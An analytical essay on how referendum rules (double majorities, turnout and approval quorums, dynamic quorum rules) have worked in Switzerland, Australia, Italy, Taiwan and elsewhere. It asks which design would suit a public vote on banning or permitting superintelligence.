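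Switzerland banned new nuclear plants by a simple majority and can lift the ban the same way. If the 2016 nuclear phase-out initiative had passed, repealing it would have required a majority of the cantons as well as of voters. People who want a prohibition on superintelligence would presumably like one that is easy to impose and hard to lift, but the Swiss system does not offer that combination. An ordinary law is fairly easy to pass but also to repeal, and the double majority that makes a constitutional article hard to remove also makes it hard to adopt.

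Switzerland's argument over its new agreements with the European Union also centres on which majorities to require. Article 140 requires majorities of both the people and the cantons for joining a supranational community, but the agreements stop well short of membership. The upper house nevertheless voted in autumn 2026 to put them to both the people and the cantons, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (2026).

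Two lower-house committees reached opposite conclusions within two days of each other. The committee on political institutions recommended a mandatory referendum with a double majority by 14 votes to 11. The foreign-affairs committee preferred an optional referendum by 15 to 10, and rejected writing the package into the constitution by 16 to 8. Le News reports that a minority on that committee wanted a double majority because of the agreements' far-reaching effects on Swiss institutions. The lower house set aside six days for the package in the session that began on 30 November.

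The dispute is partly about law, but politicians can also judge from an earlier vote how much the type of referendum matters. In December 1992, parliament asked both the people and the cantons whether to join the European Economic Area, the EU's wider single market. The treaty won 49.7% of voters but only seven of the 23 cantonal votes. A swing of half a percentage point would have produced a popular majority, but almost certainly not the five extra cantonal votes needed. Supporters of the new agreements therefore have a reason to read the constitution as calling for an optional referendum, which requires only a popular majority, while opponents have a reason to read it as requiring the cantons' approval too.

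Some of them are no doubt sincere, but nobody can choose a threshold impartially once the proposal is known and the polls are out. Governments would face the same problem with superintelligence if they waited until a company had a system ready before deciding what counts as strong public buy-in.

### Australia's section 128

Australia copied the double majority from Switzerland in its constitution of 1901. Under section 128, an amendment must first pass parliament. It then needs a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states. Voters in the two mainland territories count only towards the national total.

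Australia's record is much worse than Switzerland's for anyone who wants change. Australians have voted on 45 amendments and approved eight. Some of the blame goes to the rule that a majority of states must also approve, but Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that it shouldn't. They count only two proposals that won the people and lost the states, in 1977 and 1984. The correct count is five, because a proposal on aviation in 1937 and two on economic powers in 1946 failed in the same way. Their conclusion still holds, since the other 32 failed proposals also lost the national vote.

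Australia's 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time won 62.2% of the vote, but failed because Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania voted against it. The Swiss cantons have never overridden a majority that large.

In October 2023, Australians voted on the Voice, a proposed body to advise parliament and government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Polls had shown clear majorities for it a year earlier. Only 39.9% voted yes, and a majority in every one of the six states voted no, so it would have failed under any of the usual rules.

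The Voice referendum also shows a limit of counting by region. Indigenous Australians are under 4% of the population and a minority in every state, so the state count does not reflect their preferences. A separate count of Indigenous voters would not have helped them either, because an extra count can only block what a majority wants to impose on a minority, and in this case the majority had rejected what the minority wanted.

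Section 128 also has a narrower, less discussed protection. An amendment that changes a state's borders or reduces its share of seats in parliament also needs a majority in that state, which gives the state's voters a veto only when they stand to lose something.

### Who needs a separate count

Qvortrup and Trueblood make the general argument for separate majorities with an imaginary country in which 49% of people speak one language and 51% speak another. The country votes on a constitution that abolishes the rights of the smaller group, and 51% vote yes. Every ballot has the same weight, but the smaller group cannot block the result. Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that one has to ask "a majority of whom?" before accepting a majority, and that in deeply divided societies the required majority should include a majority in each community.

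Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement had support across both communities, but a 2004 plan to reunify Cyprus did not. The two Cypriot communities voted separately, with about 65% of Turkish Cypriots voting yes and 76% of Greek Cypriots voting no. The separate counts kept the plan from being forced on an unwilling community but also left the island divided.

This argument supports a second count only if its units match the people who need protection. In Switzerland they match less well than the rule's defenders suggest. Swissinfo describes the extra weight of small cantons as a bond between the country's languages, religions and regions. But the cantons where most people speak French or Italian have seven votes, too few to block anything alone. In 1992 all the French-speaking cantons voted to join the European Economic Area and lost to the German-speaking cantons. In 2020 all the French-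 and Italian-speaking cantons except Valais voted for the Responsible Business Initiative and lost to them again. The rule mainly protects small, rural, German-speaking cantons, whose residents share some interests but are not the country's linguistic minority.

For superintelligence, the match within a country would be even worse. A system that escaped control and killed everyone would kill people in Zurich and Appenzell alike, so no canton needs special protection from it. Wanting to be more careful about such a danger is a reason to require more votes, wherever they come from. Data centres are an exception, because their noise and their demand for power and water affect particular places. The 1979 initiative, with its 30-kilometre radius, would be a reasonable model for deciding who gets a say about them, but people living next to a data centre have no greater stake than anyone else in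 whether superintelligence should exist.

Countries have different stakes in superintelligence. Most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, and much of the profit and power would go to those two countries, while the risk would be global. People elsewhere could reasonably refuse to let an American majority decide for them. Requiring a majority of countries in a global vote would protect them, but it would distort the result far more than the Swiss rule does. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan's vote would weigh about 140,000 times as much as an Indian's in that count. The EU's Council limits this distortion by counting population as well as states.

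Within a country, dividing voters by age would make more sense than dividing them by region. A 20-year-old has perhaps 60 years to lose if superintelligence goes wrong, while a 75-year-old with heart disease has fewer years to lose and may die without a cure that superintelligence could find. But the young would also have longer to enjoy the benefits, so it isn't obvious which group would be more cautious. A rule could require a majority among voters under 40 and another among those aged 40 or over. This would be easy to run, because electoral registers already contain dates of birth and officials could hand out ballots in two colours.

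The objection is that the lines between groups are arbitrary and every added group creates another veto. If a group with a quarter of the voters has to agree separately, just over an eighth of all voters can block the proposal. Occupation would be a worse dividing line than age, since people change jobs and could do so, at least on paper, before a vote. Patients may have the most to gain, but they would be hard to register. A separate count would also do them little good, because they would want approval and a separate count can only block the proposal.

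## Italy's turnout quorum

In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law fails unless more than half of the electorate takes part, so people who want to keep the law often do better by staying at home than by voting against repeal. In Switzerland, by contrast, opponents of a proposal have to vote against it.

### What article 75 requires

Article 75 of Italy's constitution allows 500,000 voters or five regional councils to request a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. The repeal succeeds if "the majority of those eligible has voted" and most of the valid votes are yes (Italian Senate, *Constitution of the Italian Republic*, English text, 2023). Blank and spoiled ballots count towards the turnout but not towards the majority.

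Voters can't use article 75 to repeal laws on taxes, the budget or amnesties, or laws that authorise the ratification of a treaty. If Italy banned superintelligence by an ordinary law, 500,000 signatures could force a vote on lifting the ban. If it joined a treaty banning superintelligence instead, voters couldn't repeal the law authorising ratification.

Referendums on constitutional amendments have no minimum turnout. Article 138 requires each house of parliament to pass an amendment twice, at least three months apart, with an absolute majority of its members the second time. If either house falls short of two-thirds in the second vote, opponents can request a referendum, where a majority of valid votes is enough to approve the amendment. In October 2001, with turnout at 34%, Italians approved an amendment that gave the regions more power. The same rule applied to the latest such referendum,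 held in March 2026 on separate careers for judges and prosecutors.

The quorum protects parliament's decisions from small, highly motivated groups. It applies to referendums that repeal laws parliament has passed, but not to those on constitutional amendments, which parliament has already approved twice by the time voters see them. This is why the constitution is easier to change by referendum than an ordinary law.

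### Nuclear power, embryos and the June 2025 votes

| Vote | What a yes would repeal | Turnout | Yes, share of valid votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | The state's power to override municipalities that refused a nuclear plant | 65.1% | 80.6% | Repealed |
| June 2005 | The ban on embryo research | 25.6% | 88% | Quorum missed |
| June 2011 | The law allowing new nuclear plants | 54.8% | 94.1% | Repealed |
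| June 2025 | Employment rules (four questions) | about 30% | 87% to 89% | Quorum missed |
| June 2025 | The ten-year residence requirement for citizenship | about 30% | about 65% | Quorum missed |

The 1987 vote came a year and a half after Chernobyl. Of the two other questions that day, one concerned payments to towns that hosted power stations, and the other concerned the state electricity company's share in nuclear plants abroad. None of the three banned nuclear power, but governments took the results as a rejection of it and closed the last plants by 1990.

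When Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back, opponents forced another vote, held three months after the Fukushima accident. The government suspended its plans, hoping to avoid the referendum, but the courts let it go ahead. About 51% of the whole electorate voted for repeal, so it would have passed even if every opponent had stayed at home.

The 2005 referendum on embryo research is the closest Italian parallel to lifting a prohibition on superintelligence, because the quorum was an obstacle for people who wanted to permit a technology, whereas in both nuclear votes it was an obstacle for people who wanted to stop one. A 2004 law on fertility treatment had banned research on human embryos. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged Catholics not to vote on ending the ban. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010)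 gives a turnout of 25.6%, which means that roughly 22% of the electorate voted to end the research ban and 3% voted to keep it.

The ban survived, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court declined to remove it. But the result doesn't show whether most Italians wanted the ban, because nobody can tell which non-voters followed the cardinal's advice and which had no opinion or had other plans.

In June 2025, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni abstained more visibly by going to her polling station in Rome but declining to take the ballot papers, so she did not count towards the turnout.

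The quorum has become much harder to reach. From 1974 to 1995, Italians voted on repealing laws on nine occasions, and turnout was too low only in 1990. They did so on ten occasions from 1997 to 2025, and turnout was high enough only in 2011.

In 2016, Matteo Renzi's government tried to lower the quorum for referendums requested by at least 800,000 voters, from half the electorate to half the turnout at the last general election. The change was part of a large package of constitutional amendments, which voters rejected that December in a referendum that had no quorum. Turnout at the 2022 election was 64%, so the 2025 proposals would have needed 32% and would still have narrowly missed the quorum.

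After the 2025 votes, politicians in the governing coalition proposed requiring more signatures to call a referendum, while opposing campaigners began collecting signatures for a bill to abolish the quorum. Either change would require amending article 75 through the slow procedure in article 138.

### The arithmetic of staying at home

Suppose 40% of the electorate would vote yes, 15% would vote no, and the other 45% never vote. If all the opponents turn out, turnout is 55% and the yes side wins with 73% of the vote. If they all stay at home, turnout falls to 40% and the proposal fails, although nobody has voted against it.

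Only a third of the opponents have to stay at home for the quorum to fail, because turnout is then exactly 50%, which is not a majority of the electorate.

More generally, let *y* be the share of the electorate that would vote yes, *n* the share that would vote no, and *q* the quorum. With everyone voting, the proposal passes if *y* is larger than *n* and *y* + *n* is larger than *q*. With every opponent at home, it passes only if *y* alone is larger than *q*. A boycott therefore changes the result when

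*n* < *y* ≤ *q* < *y* + *n*.

The yes side has more supporters than the no side but can't reach the quorum unless some opponents vote. The share of opponents who have to stay at home to block the quorum is (*y* + *n* − *q*) / *n*, or one third in the example.

This explains why the quorum went from a moderate requirement to a severe one as Italians voted less, even though the text of article 75 hasn't changed. In the 1974 referendum on divorce, when turnout was about 88%, a boycott would have needed at least 38% of the electorate to succeed. If turnout can now be expected to reach 64% at most, a boycott by 14% is enough. A proposal could then have the support of 78% of everyone willing to vote (50 out of 64) and still fail.

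Boycotts can also backfire. Suppose 42% of the electorate would vote yes and 45% would vote no. The opponents would win if they all voted or if they all stayed at home. But if most of them stay at home because they think they are in the minority, and only 10% of the electorate votes no, those no votes raise turnout from 42% to 52%, which meets the quorum, and the proposal passes by 42 to 10.

Voting theorists call this kind of result a no-show paradox, and *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* discusses it as a defect of turnout quorums. This defect is worse than the bias of a two-thirds rule, because a no vote under that rule never helps the yes side.

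Turnout quorums have defeated proposals that would have passed if more opponents had voted. Oregon had a 50% turnout quorum for local votes on property tax from 1997. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a study by the League of Oregon Cities which found that 141 of 1,117 proposals failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if enough extra voters had turned up to meet the quorum, even if they had all voted no. In Italy in 1999, 91.5% of voters chose to abolish the proportional part of the electoral system, but the referendum failed because turnout was only 49.6%. It would have passed if about 200,000 more opponents had voted.

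### What going to the polls reveals

Article 48 of the Italian constitution makes the vote secret and calls voting a civic duty. A boycott campaign encourages people to neglect that duty and weakens the secrecy of the votes of those who take part. In the example with 40% in favour, if every opponent boycotts, everyone at the polling station is voting yes. In the 2005 referendum on embryo research, a neighbour who saw someone go in to vote could have guessed yes and been right 88% of the time.

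*How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) warns that this allows social and political pressure. Germany experienced this in June 1926, when it voted on whether to confiscate the property of the former royal families. Right-wing parties called for a boycott, so going to vote amounted to publicly declaring support, and there were complaints that rural landowners intimidated their labourers. More than 90% of those who voted said yes, but the vote was void because yes votes fell far short of half the electorate.

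Turning out reveals much more about a person's view than staying at home does. In the example, 60% of the electorate stays at home and only a quarter of those people are opponents, so abstaining reveals little. Turning out reveals more when more of the opponents boycott. On the citizenship question in 2025, about a third of the votes were no, so attendance was a much poorer clue to how someone had voted.

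The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) that governments not publish lists of who has voted. That helps, but Italian polling officials also stamp each voter's card. In a vote on superintelligence, an AI company could ask its employees to show the stamp, which would be nearly as good as seeing their ballots. And in a town where most people feared the technology, the few who went to vote would be easy to identify.

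### Whether a quorum raises turnout

People usually defend turnout quorums as a way to ensure that enough voters care about the question. Herrera and Mattozzi tested this argument with a model in which turnout depends on campaigning. One party wants a reform and the other opposes it. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to the polls, without knowing exactly how many it has. Supporters vote if the campaign gives them enough reason to outweigh the trouble of voting. The reform passes if it wins a majority and turnout reaches the quorum.

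In their worked example, winning is worth four units to each party, and the two sides start out equally likely to have more support.

| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16%, or none | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

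With a quorum of 25%, the status quo party stops campaigning and hopes for low turnout. The reform party spends more because it has to reach the quorum alone, but not enough to make up for the other party's missing campaign. With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is below the quorum, although it would have been 50% without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. In this example, a government that wants 40% turnout should set the quorum at only 12%.

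The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that nobody votes without a campaign. If the model included some committed voters, turnout would not fall to zero, and both parties might keep campaigning at a higher quorum.

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a quorum to protect the status quo. The reform is more likely to pass there than it would be without a quorum, because opponents have given up on winning the count. At these levels of spending, it passes whenever more than about 41% of the public supports it. In the second of their 2010 papers, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães reach a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which individual voters weigh whether their own vote will matter. They find that quorums can work against the status quo and favour minorities.

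Evidence from real votes also suggests that turnout quorums reduce turnout. In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) examined every referendum from 1970 to 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union, and found that a quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. However, countries choose their own rules, so some of the difference may come from whatever led them to adopt a quorum.

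Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers assign the rule. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) found that turnout quorums reduced participation and made complete boycotts by supporters of the status quo much more likely. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) describes a later version with groups of nine players, a quorum of four and a small reward just for voting, to imitate a sense of civic duty. The quorum still kept opponents of the proposal away. An approval quorum, which counts only yes votes, had almost no such effect.

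Their calculations also show that a turnout quorum makes the result hard to predict. When the status quo has slightly more supporters on average, there are three patterns of behaviour in which no single player would gain by acting differently. 82% of the status quo's supporters vote in the first, 27% in the second and none in the third. Without a quorum, there is only one such pattern. Laboratory groups are small and lack the parties and bishops that coordinate a national electorate, but the Italian results suggest that real voters have moved between such patterns too. In 1991, 62.5% voted even though the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi had suggested that Italians go to the beach.

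### The Venice Commission and its critics

The Venice Commission advises against turnout quorums for any referendum. The Council of Europe code gives the example of a proposal that 48% of the electorate supports and 5% opposes, while 47% do not intend to vote. The 5% can defeat it by staying at home. Their absence from the campaign also makes other people less likely to vote. When the opposition is weak, the authorities may be tempted to falsify the turnout.

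The commission's 2007 guidelines took the same position on approval quorums, but under the 2022 revision an approval quorum or a special majority is acceptable on matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession or a change of political system. This exception does not cover turnout quorums.

Qvortrup and Trueblood hold the opposite view, that turnout requirements "are always defensible" in binding referendums on constitutional change, the kind for which Italy has no such requirement. They think changes that are so hard to reverse should have broad and active support. They also argue that a turnout requirement makes it harder for a government to push through a change few people want, and that it encourages participation without forcing anyone to vote.

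They criticize the Venice Commission's 2007 text, in which the Commission objected that a turnout quorum "assimilates voters who abstain to those who vote no". They reply that a proposal that fails on turnout has not suffered the same political defeat as one that voters reject. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about boycotts, which they never discuss. They also write that there is "nothing valuable to be lost" by requiring a minimum turnout, but they count participation as a good in itself, and participation is lost if a quorum keeps more than one voter in ten at home.

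Their own examples fit other rules better than a turnout quorum. One is the 1973 vote in Northern Ireland on staying in the United Kingdom, which nearly all nationalists boycotted. Turnout was still about 59%, enough to meet a 50% quorum, and the nationalists' refusal would have counted only under a rule requiring a separate majority among them. Another is Crimea in 2014, where the authorities reported 83% turnout. Outsiders widely doubted that figure, which illustrates the commission's point about falsification. The Weimar rule that the Nazis abolished was an approval quorum, since it required half of the registered voters to endorse an amendment.

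For a vote on superintelligence, Qvortrup and Trueblood are right that an irreversible decision should need more than a bare majority of those who vote. But the Venice Commission has the stronger argument about turnout quorums, and since 2022 its code has allowed other ways to raise the threshold. Ending a prohibition on superintelligence might not legally be a constitutional question, but it could change people's lives more than most constitutional amendments do.

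Supporters of a prohibition might still like a turnout quorum, since they could win by urging a boycott, as the Italian bishops did in 2005. But if they misjudged the turnout, they could lose a vote they would have won by taking part, and they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Even a successful boycott might not protect the prohibition for long. In Portugal, a 2007 referendum on legalising abortion won a majority but missed its quorum, and parliament legalised abortion the same year. If 90% of the ballots favoured superintelligence but the vote missed its quorum, AI companies would ask the legislature to lift the prohibition anyway.

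A boycott would also make the debate one-sided. The people most worried about superintelligence would have a reason to keep quiet, so voters would hear mainly from those who want to build it.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested an alternative with the opposite effect, called a rejection quorum. The status quo wins if a set share of the electorate votes against the proposal, however many vote for it. If the share were 25%, opponents of superintelligence could keep the prohibition by getting a quarter of all eligible voters to vote no, and staying at home would gain them nothing. Like a two-thirds requirement, the rule gives a minority a veto, but the minority has to vote to use it. The proposal could still pass on a very low turnout, so the rule would also need a minimum number of yes votes.

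## Taiwan's approval quorum and the 2025 reactor vote

On 23 August 2025, Taiwanese voters backed restarting the island's last nuclear plant by almost three to one, but the proposal failed because it did not meet Taiwan's approval quorum. Under article 29 of the Referendum Act, yes votes must outnumber no votes and also reach a quarter of all eligible voters (International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*).

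Until the end of 2017 Taiwan had a turnout quorum like Italy's, which required half of the electorate to take part. All six national referendums held under that rule, in 2004 and 2008, fell short of the quorum. The legislature then switched to the 25% approval quorum and rejected a motion from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) for 20%, as the Taipei Times (2017) reported. Leaving aside spoiled ballots, any proposal that would have passed under the old rule also passes under the new one, because a majority at 50% turnout or higher is more than a quarter of the electorate.

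### Three votes on nuclear power

| Vote | Yes | No | Yes, share of valid votes | Turnout | Yes, share of electorate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018: remove the legal deadline for closing all reactors by 2025 | 5,895,560 | 4,014,215 | 59.5% | 55% | 30% | Passed |
| August 2025: let the Maanshan plant run again if regulators find it safe | 4,341,432 | 1,511,693 | 74.2% | 29.5% | 21.7% | Failed |
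| November 2026: use nuclear power and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 62.0% | 62.8% | 37.2% | Passed (provisional count) |

The 2025 figures come from the Central Election Commission's *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表* (2025). The proposal needed 5,000,523 yes votes, according to Focus Taiwan (2025), so it fell short by 659,091 votes, or 3.3% of the electorate. Yes votes made up a larger share of valid votes for this proposal than for any other in the table, yet it was the only one to fail.

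The date mattered because the votes of 2018 and 2026 coincided with local elections, which bring people to the polls anyway. After the 2018 result, a legislature controlled by the anti-nuclear Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) moved referendums to a separate Saturday in August, every two years. In 2025, with the KMT and a smaller ally in the majority, the legislature allowed them on election days again. Both changes affected how hard the 25% quorum was to reach without amending the quorum itself. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) concludes that the higher turnout decided the 2026 outcome. The 2025 results hint at the same effect. In Taichung, where three districts were also voting that day on whether to recall their legislators, yes votes reached 26.7% of the electorate, compared with about 22% in Taoyuan, another large city (Central Election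 Commission).

The failed vote did not rule out restarting the Maanshan plant. In a statement that evening, the state utility, Taipower, promised to respect the result and announced a safety check of the plant (Taipower (2025)). President Lai Ching-te, of the DPP, said Taiwan might consider advanced nuclear technology later if it became safer, according to Firstpost's *Taiwan nuclear referendum fails to meet legal threshold* (2025). In May 2025 the legislature had already changed the law to let reactors run for 60 years instead of 40, and the referendum did not affect that change. Taipower applied to restart Maanshan in March 2026, and the regulator finished reviewing the plan in September. The economy minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028, although more inspections and safety assessments are required first (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart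 plan* (2026)).

This was awkward for a party that had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. The KMT demanded an apology from Lai, as the Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reported, and put a new question on the November ballot. The party wrote the question itself and included a promise to "revitalise the economy". The Cabinet said it respected the result but would keep expanding renewable energy. The vote does not repeal the phase-out provisions still in law or authorise a restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

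The 2018 vote had even less effect. Voters removed the 2025 deadline from the law, but two months later the economy minister ruled out any extensions or restarts, and the last reactor closed in May 2025. The government also prepared to reopen a reactor after the 2025 referendum failed. An approval quorum for superintelligence would be just as weak unless the law banned building the system without a successful vote.

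### What 40% of the electorate means in votes

An approval quorum is a supermajority requirement that changes with turnout. If the quorum is *q* and the turnout is *t*, the yes side needs a share of *q*/*t* of the votes cast, or a simple majority if *q*/*t* is below one half.

| Turnout | Share of votes needed with a 25% quorum | Share of votes needed with a 40% quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83.3% | Impossible |
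| 40% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 50% | Simple majority | 80% |
| 60% | Simple majority | 66.7% |
| 70% | Simple majority | 57.1% |
| 80% | Simple majority | Simple majority |

On 1 March 1979, Scotland voted on whether to bring into force an act giving it an elected assembly. George Cunningham, a Labour member of parliament who opposed his own government's plan, had persuaded the House of Commons to add a 40% rule. If fewer than 40% of those entitled to vote said yes, the government had to put an order repealing the act before parliament. Yes won by 1,230,937 votes to 1,153,502, or 51.6%, but turnout was about 64%, so yes votes came from 32.9% of the electorate. At that turnout, yes would have needed nearly 63% of the vote to meet the threshold.

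The rule required an accurate count of the electorate, which nobody had. Electoral registers contain people who have died, moved or registered twice, and under an approval quorum each of those names makes a yes harder to achieve. If a tenth of the names on a register are false, a 40% quorum requires the votes of 44.4% of actual eligible voters. Ministers took about 90,000 names off the Scottish total to correct for this, but that number was an estimate, and campaigners complained that dead people were being counted as no votes. The errors did not decide the result, however. The 1.23 million yes votes would have been 40% of the electorate only if another 670,000 names, or 18% of the corrected total, had been false. In a closer vote, the losers could reasonably have gone to court over the register.

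The Scottish National Party, angry that the government would not press ahead with the assembly, helped bring the government down on 28 March, when it lost a confidence vote by 311 to 310. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the election that followed and repealed the act. Scotland voted again in 1997, this time with a simple majority as the threshold, and 74.3% of voters backed a parliament. They made up about 45% of the electorate, so the result would also have met Cunningham's condition.

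Denmark has a similar rule, which has caused less conflict. A constitutional amendment must pass parliament, pass again unchanged after a general election, and then win a referendum with a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the electorate, the approval quorum given in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023). The quorum used to be 45%. In 1939 an amendment won 92% of the votes but failed because turnout was only 49% and the yes votes came to 44.5% of the electorate. In 1953 a new constitution narrowly passed with 45.8% and lowered the quorum to 40%. The package also allowed a princess to inherit the throne, which probably raised turnout. Denmark has not amended its constitution since.

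For ordinary laws, Denmark applies the quorum to no votes instead of yes votes. If a third of the members of parliament demand a referendum on a bill, the bill fails only if a majority votes no and those no voters make up at least 30% of the electorate. Abstentions therefore make the constitution harder to change but help ordinary bills pass. The same combination of rules could be used for superintelligence, so that abstentions would help a prohibition pass when parliament proposes one and make it harder to lift afterwards.

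### Why opponents have less reason to stay at home

Under an approval quorum, unlike Italy's turnout quorum, a no vote can never help a proposal pass. An extra no vote might defeat a proposal that has enough yes votes to meet the quorum, but it makes no difference to one that doesn't, because that proposal fails anyway.

Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, built a formal argument on this difference. In their model, voters know roughly how opinion is divided but not how many people will be able to vote. An opponent considers the cases in which one more no vote would change the result. With a turnout quorum, that vote could either meet the quorum and let the proposal pass, or stop the proposal from winning the count. Maniquet and Morelli prove that the first case is more likely than the second when other opponents stay home, even if everyone expects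 turnout to reach the quorum. With an approval quorum, only the second case remains, so voting no is never worse for an opponent than abstaining and is sometimes better.

Their main theorem applies even to a government that cares about participation and wants a proposal to pass only if it has a majority and enough people hold a view either way. Such a government still does better with an approval quorum than with a turnout quorum set at the same number. Suppose the quorum is 30%, with 35% of the electorate in favour and 45% against. Under a turnout quorum, the opponents may boycott the vote, and the proposal can then pass with 35%. Under an approval quorum, the opponents vote and the proposal loses.

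The theorem compares quorums of the same size, so it is of limited use to a government choosing between quorums of different sizes. If 35% of the electorate favours a proposal and 20% opposes it, the proposal fails under a 50% approval quorum, and it also fails under a 50% turnout quorum if opponents boycott the vote. At 50%, the two rules do equally well by Maniquet and Morelli's measure. Taiwan gained more from its reform because it halved the quorum as well as switching from turnout to approval.

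Their basic model also assumes that voting takes no effort. When Vorobyev and colleagues added a small effort, such as the time it takes to get to a polling station, most of the difference between the two rules disappeared. An opponent who expects the yes side to miss the quorum can stay home. If the quorum is more than half of those who might vote, a no vote can never change the result, because a yes side that reached the quorum would already have a majority. Their worked examples have electorates of about ten people, so they are a better guide to incentives than to the size of the effect in a country. In the laboratory experiments by Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, approval quorums kept hardly any opponents from voting.

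Taiwan's record fits both accounts. In December 2021 the DPP campaigned for no votes on four proposals, one of them to finish a fourth nuclear plant, and no votes outnumbered yes votes on all four. An Italian government in that position would have urged people not to vote. But between August 2025 and November 2026 the no vote on nuclear power tripled, while the yes vote rose by 71%. Some people may have changed their minds, and the questions were different, but it looks as though many opponents skipped the 2025 vote because they expected the proposal to fail without them. If so, the 74% yes share in 2025 overstated support for the plant. Opponents who stay at home for this reason do far less damage than an Italian boycott, since they can vote whenever the yes side looks strong enough to reach the quorum.

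### Whether silence should count against a proposal

The objection to any approval quorum is that people with no opinion can defeat a proposal by not voting. In 2025, 70% of Taiwan's voters stayed away from the reactor referendum, and two explanations for this have little to do with whether the reactor was safe. Li, Ho and Chen, in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, attribute the low turnout to voter fatigue after a large round of recall elections less than a month earlier. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform (2025), which had campaigned against the restart, attributed it to people's dislike of "partisan catfights".

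A higher quorum makes this worse. Amendments to Taiwan's constitution need yes votes from half of the electorate. On the day of the 2022 local elections, Taiwan voted on a proposal to lower the voting age from 20 to 18. All the main parties supported it and it won more yes votes than no votes, but it got 5.64 million of the 9.62 million yes votes it needed, according to the Taipei Times' *2022 ELECTIONS* (2022). At a turnout of 59%, it needed about 85% of the vote to pass.

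Whether this is a defect depends on what the vote is for. Lowering the voting age from 20 posed no serious risk to other voters, so their indifference was a poor reason to block it. Superintelligence would expose everyone to the same danger, including people who didn't vote. Someone who stays at home has not agreed to that, and "buy-in" suggests that people have to agree, not just fail to object. Of the rules discussed so far, only an approval quorum directly measures how much of the electorate agrees. Taiwan's 25% would be a low bar, though, because a proposal could pass with three-quarters of the electorate opposed or silent.

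### A required lead that depends on turnout

An approval quorum doesn't count people who haven't voted as supporters of a proposal. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) instead uses the votes already cast to estimate what those people want.

In their model, an official must accept or reject a proposal before a fixed deadline and wants to do what most of the electorate prefers. Votes arrive in random order. Each day the official can stop and adopt whichever side is ahead, or wait for more votes at a fixed penalty. A correct decision brings a fixed reward, and every level of support is equally likely at the outset.

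Suppose there are seven voters and yes leads by one. The chance that most of the seven favour yes is 79% after one vote, 76% after three, 79% after five and 100% after seven, so a one-vote lead is least convincing midway through the count. With 497 voters, the dip is much deeper. A lead of 20 is almost conclusive if the first 20 voters all agree, has about a 4% chance of being wrong after 250 votes, and can't be overturned after 480.

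The lead that justifies stopping therefore rises with turnout at first and then falls. On a graph of lead against votes cast, the region where the official should wait is shaped like a lens. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, because there are fewer votes left to wait for. Bhatt and colleagues approximate the rule with a formula. If *N* is the size of the electorate, *s* the number of votes cast and *d* the lead, the official stops when

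*d*²/*s* × *N*/(*N* − *s*) ≥ *c*,

where *c* is a threshold that falls to zero at the deadline. The first factor compares the lead with the variation one would expect from chance, and the second grows as the pool of remaining voters runs out.

Under an approval quorum, by contrast, each extra no vote reduces the lead a proposal needs. With 1,000 eligible voters and a 40% quorum, a proposal needs a lead of 300 if 500 people vote (400 to 100) but only 100 if 700 vote (400 to 300).

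Bhatt and colleagues see their result as a justification for quorums, since a small early lead may not reflect the whole electorate. But in a national vote, their reasoning justifies only a tiny quorum. If 52% of voters favour a proposal, about 2,600 randomly chosen votes are usually enough to bring the chance of error down to 2%. Taiwan's 2025 vote had 5.85 million valid votes, more than 2,000 times that number. Real quorums guard against the possibility that voters differ from non-voters, which the model excludes by assuming that votes arrive at random.

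They tested the rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote online on spending and software changes. Polkadot already lowers the required approval and turnout over 28 days. They kept 952 of the 1,824 referendums between June 2023 and October 2025 and set the rule's parameters on the earlier half. They then replayed the votes in the later half to see when the rule would have ended each vote. They counted each account once, although Polkadot weights votes by tokens.

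| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the final majority of accounts | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

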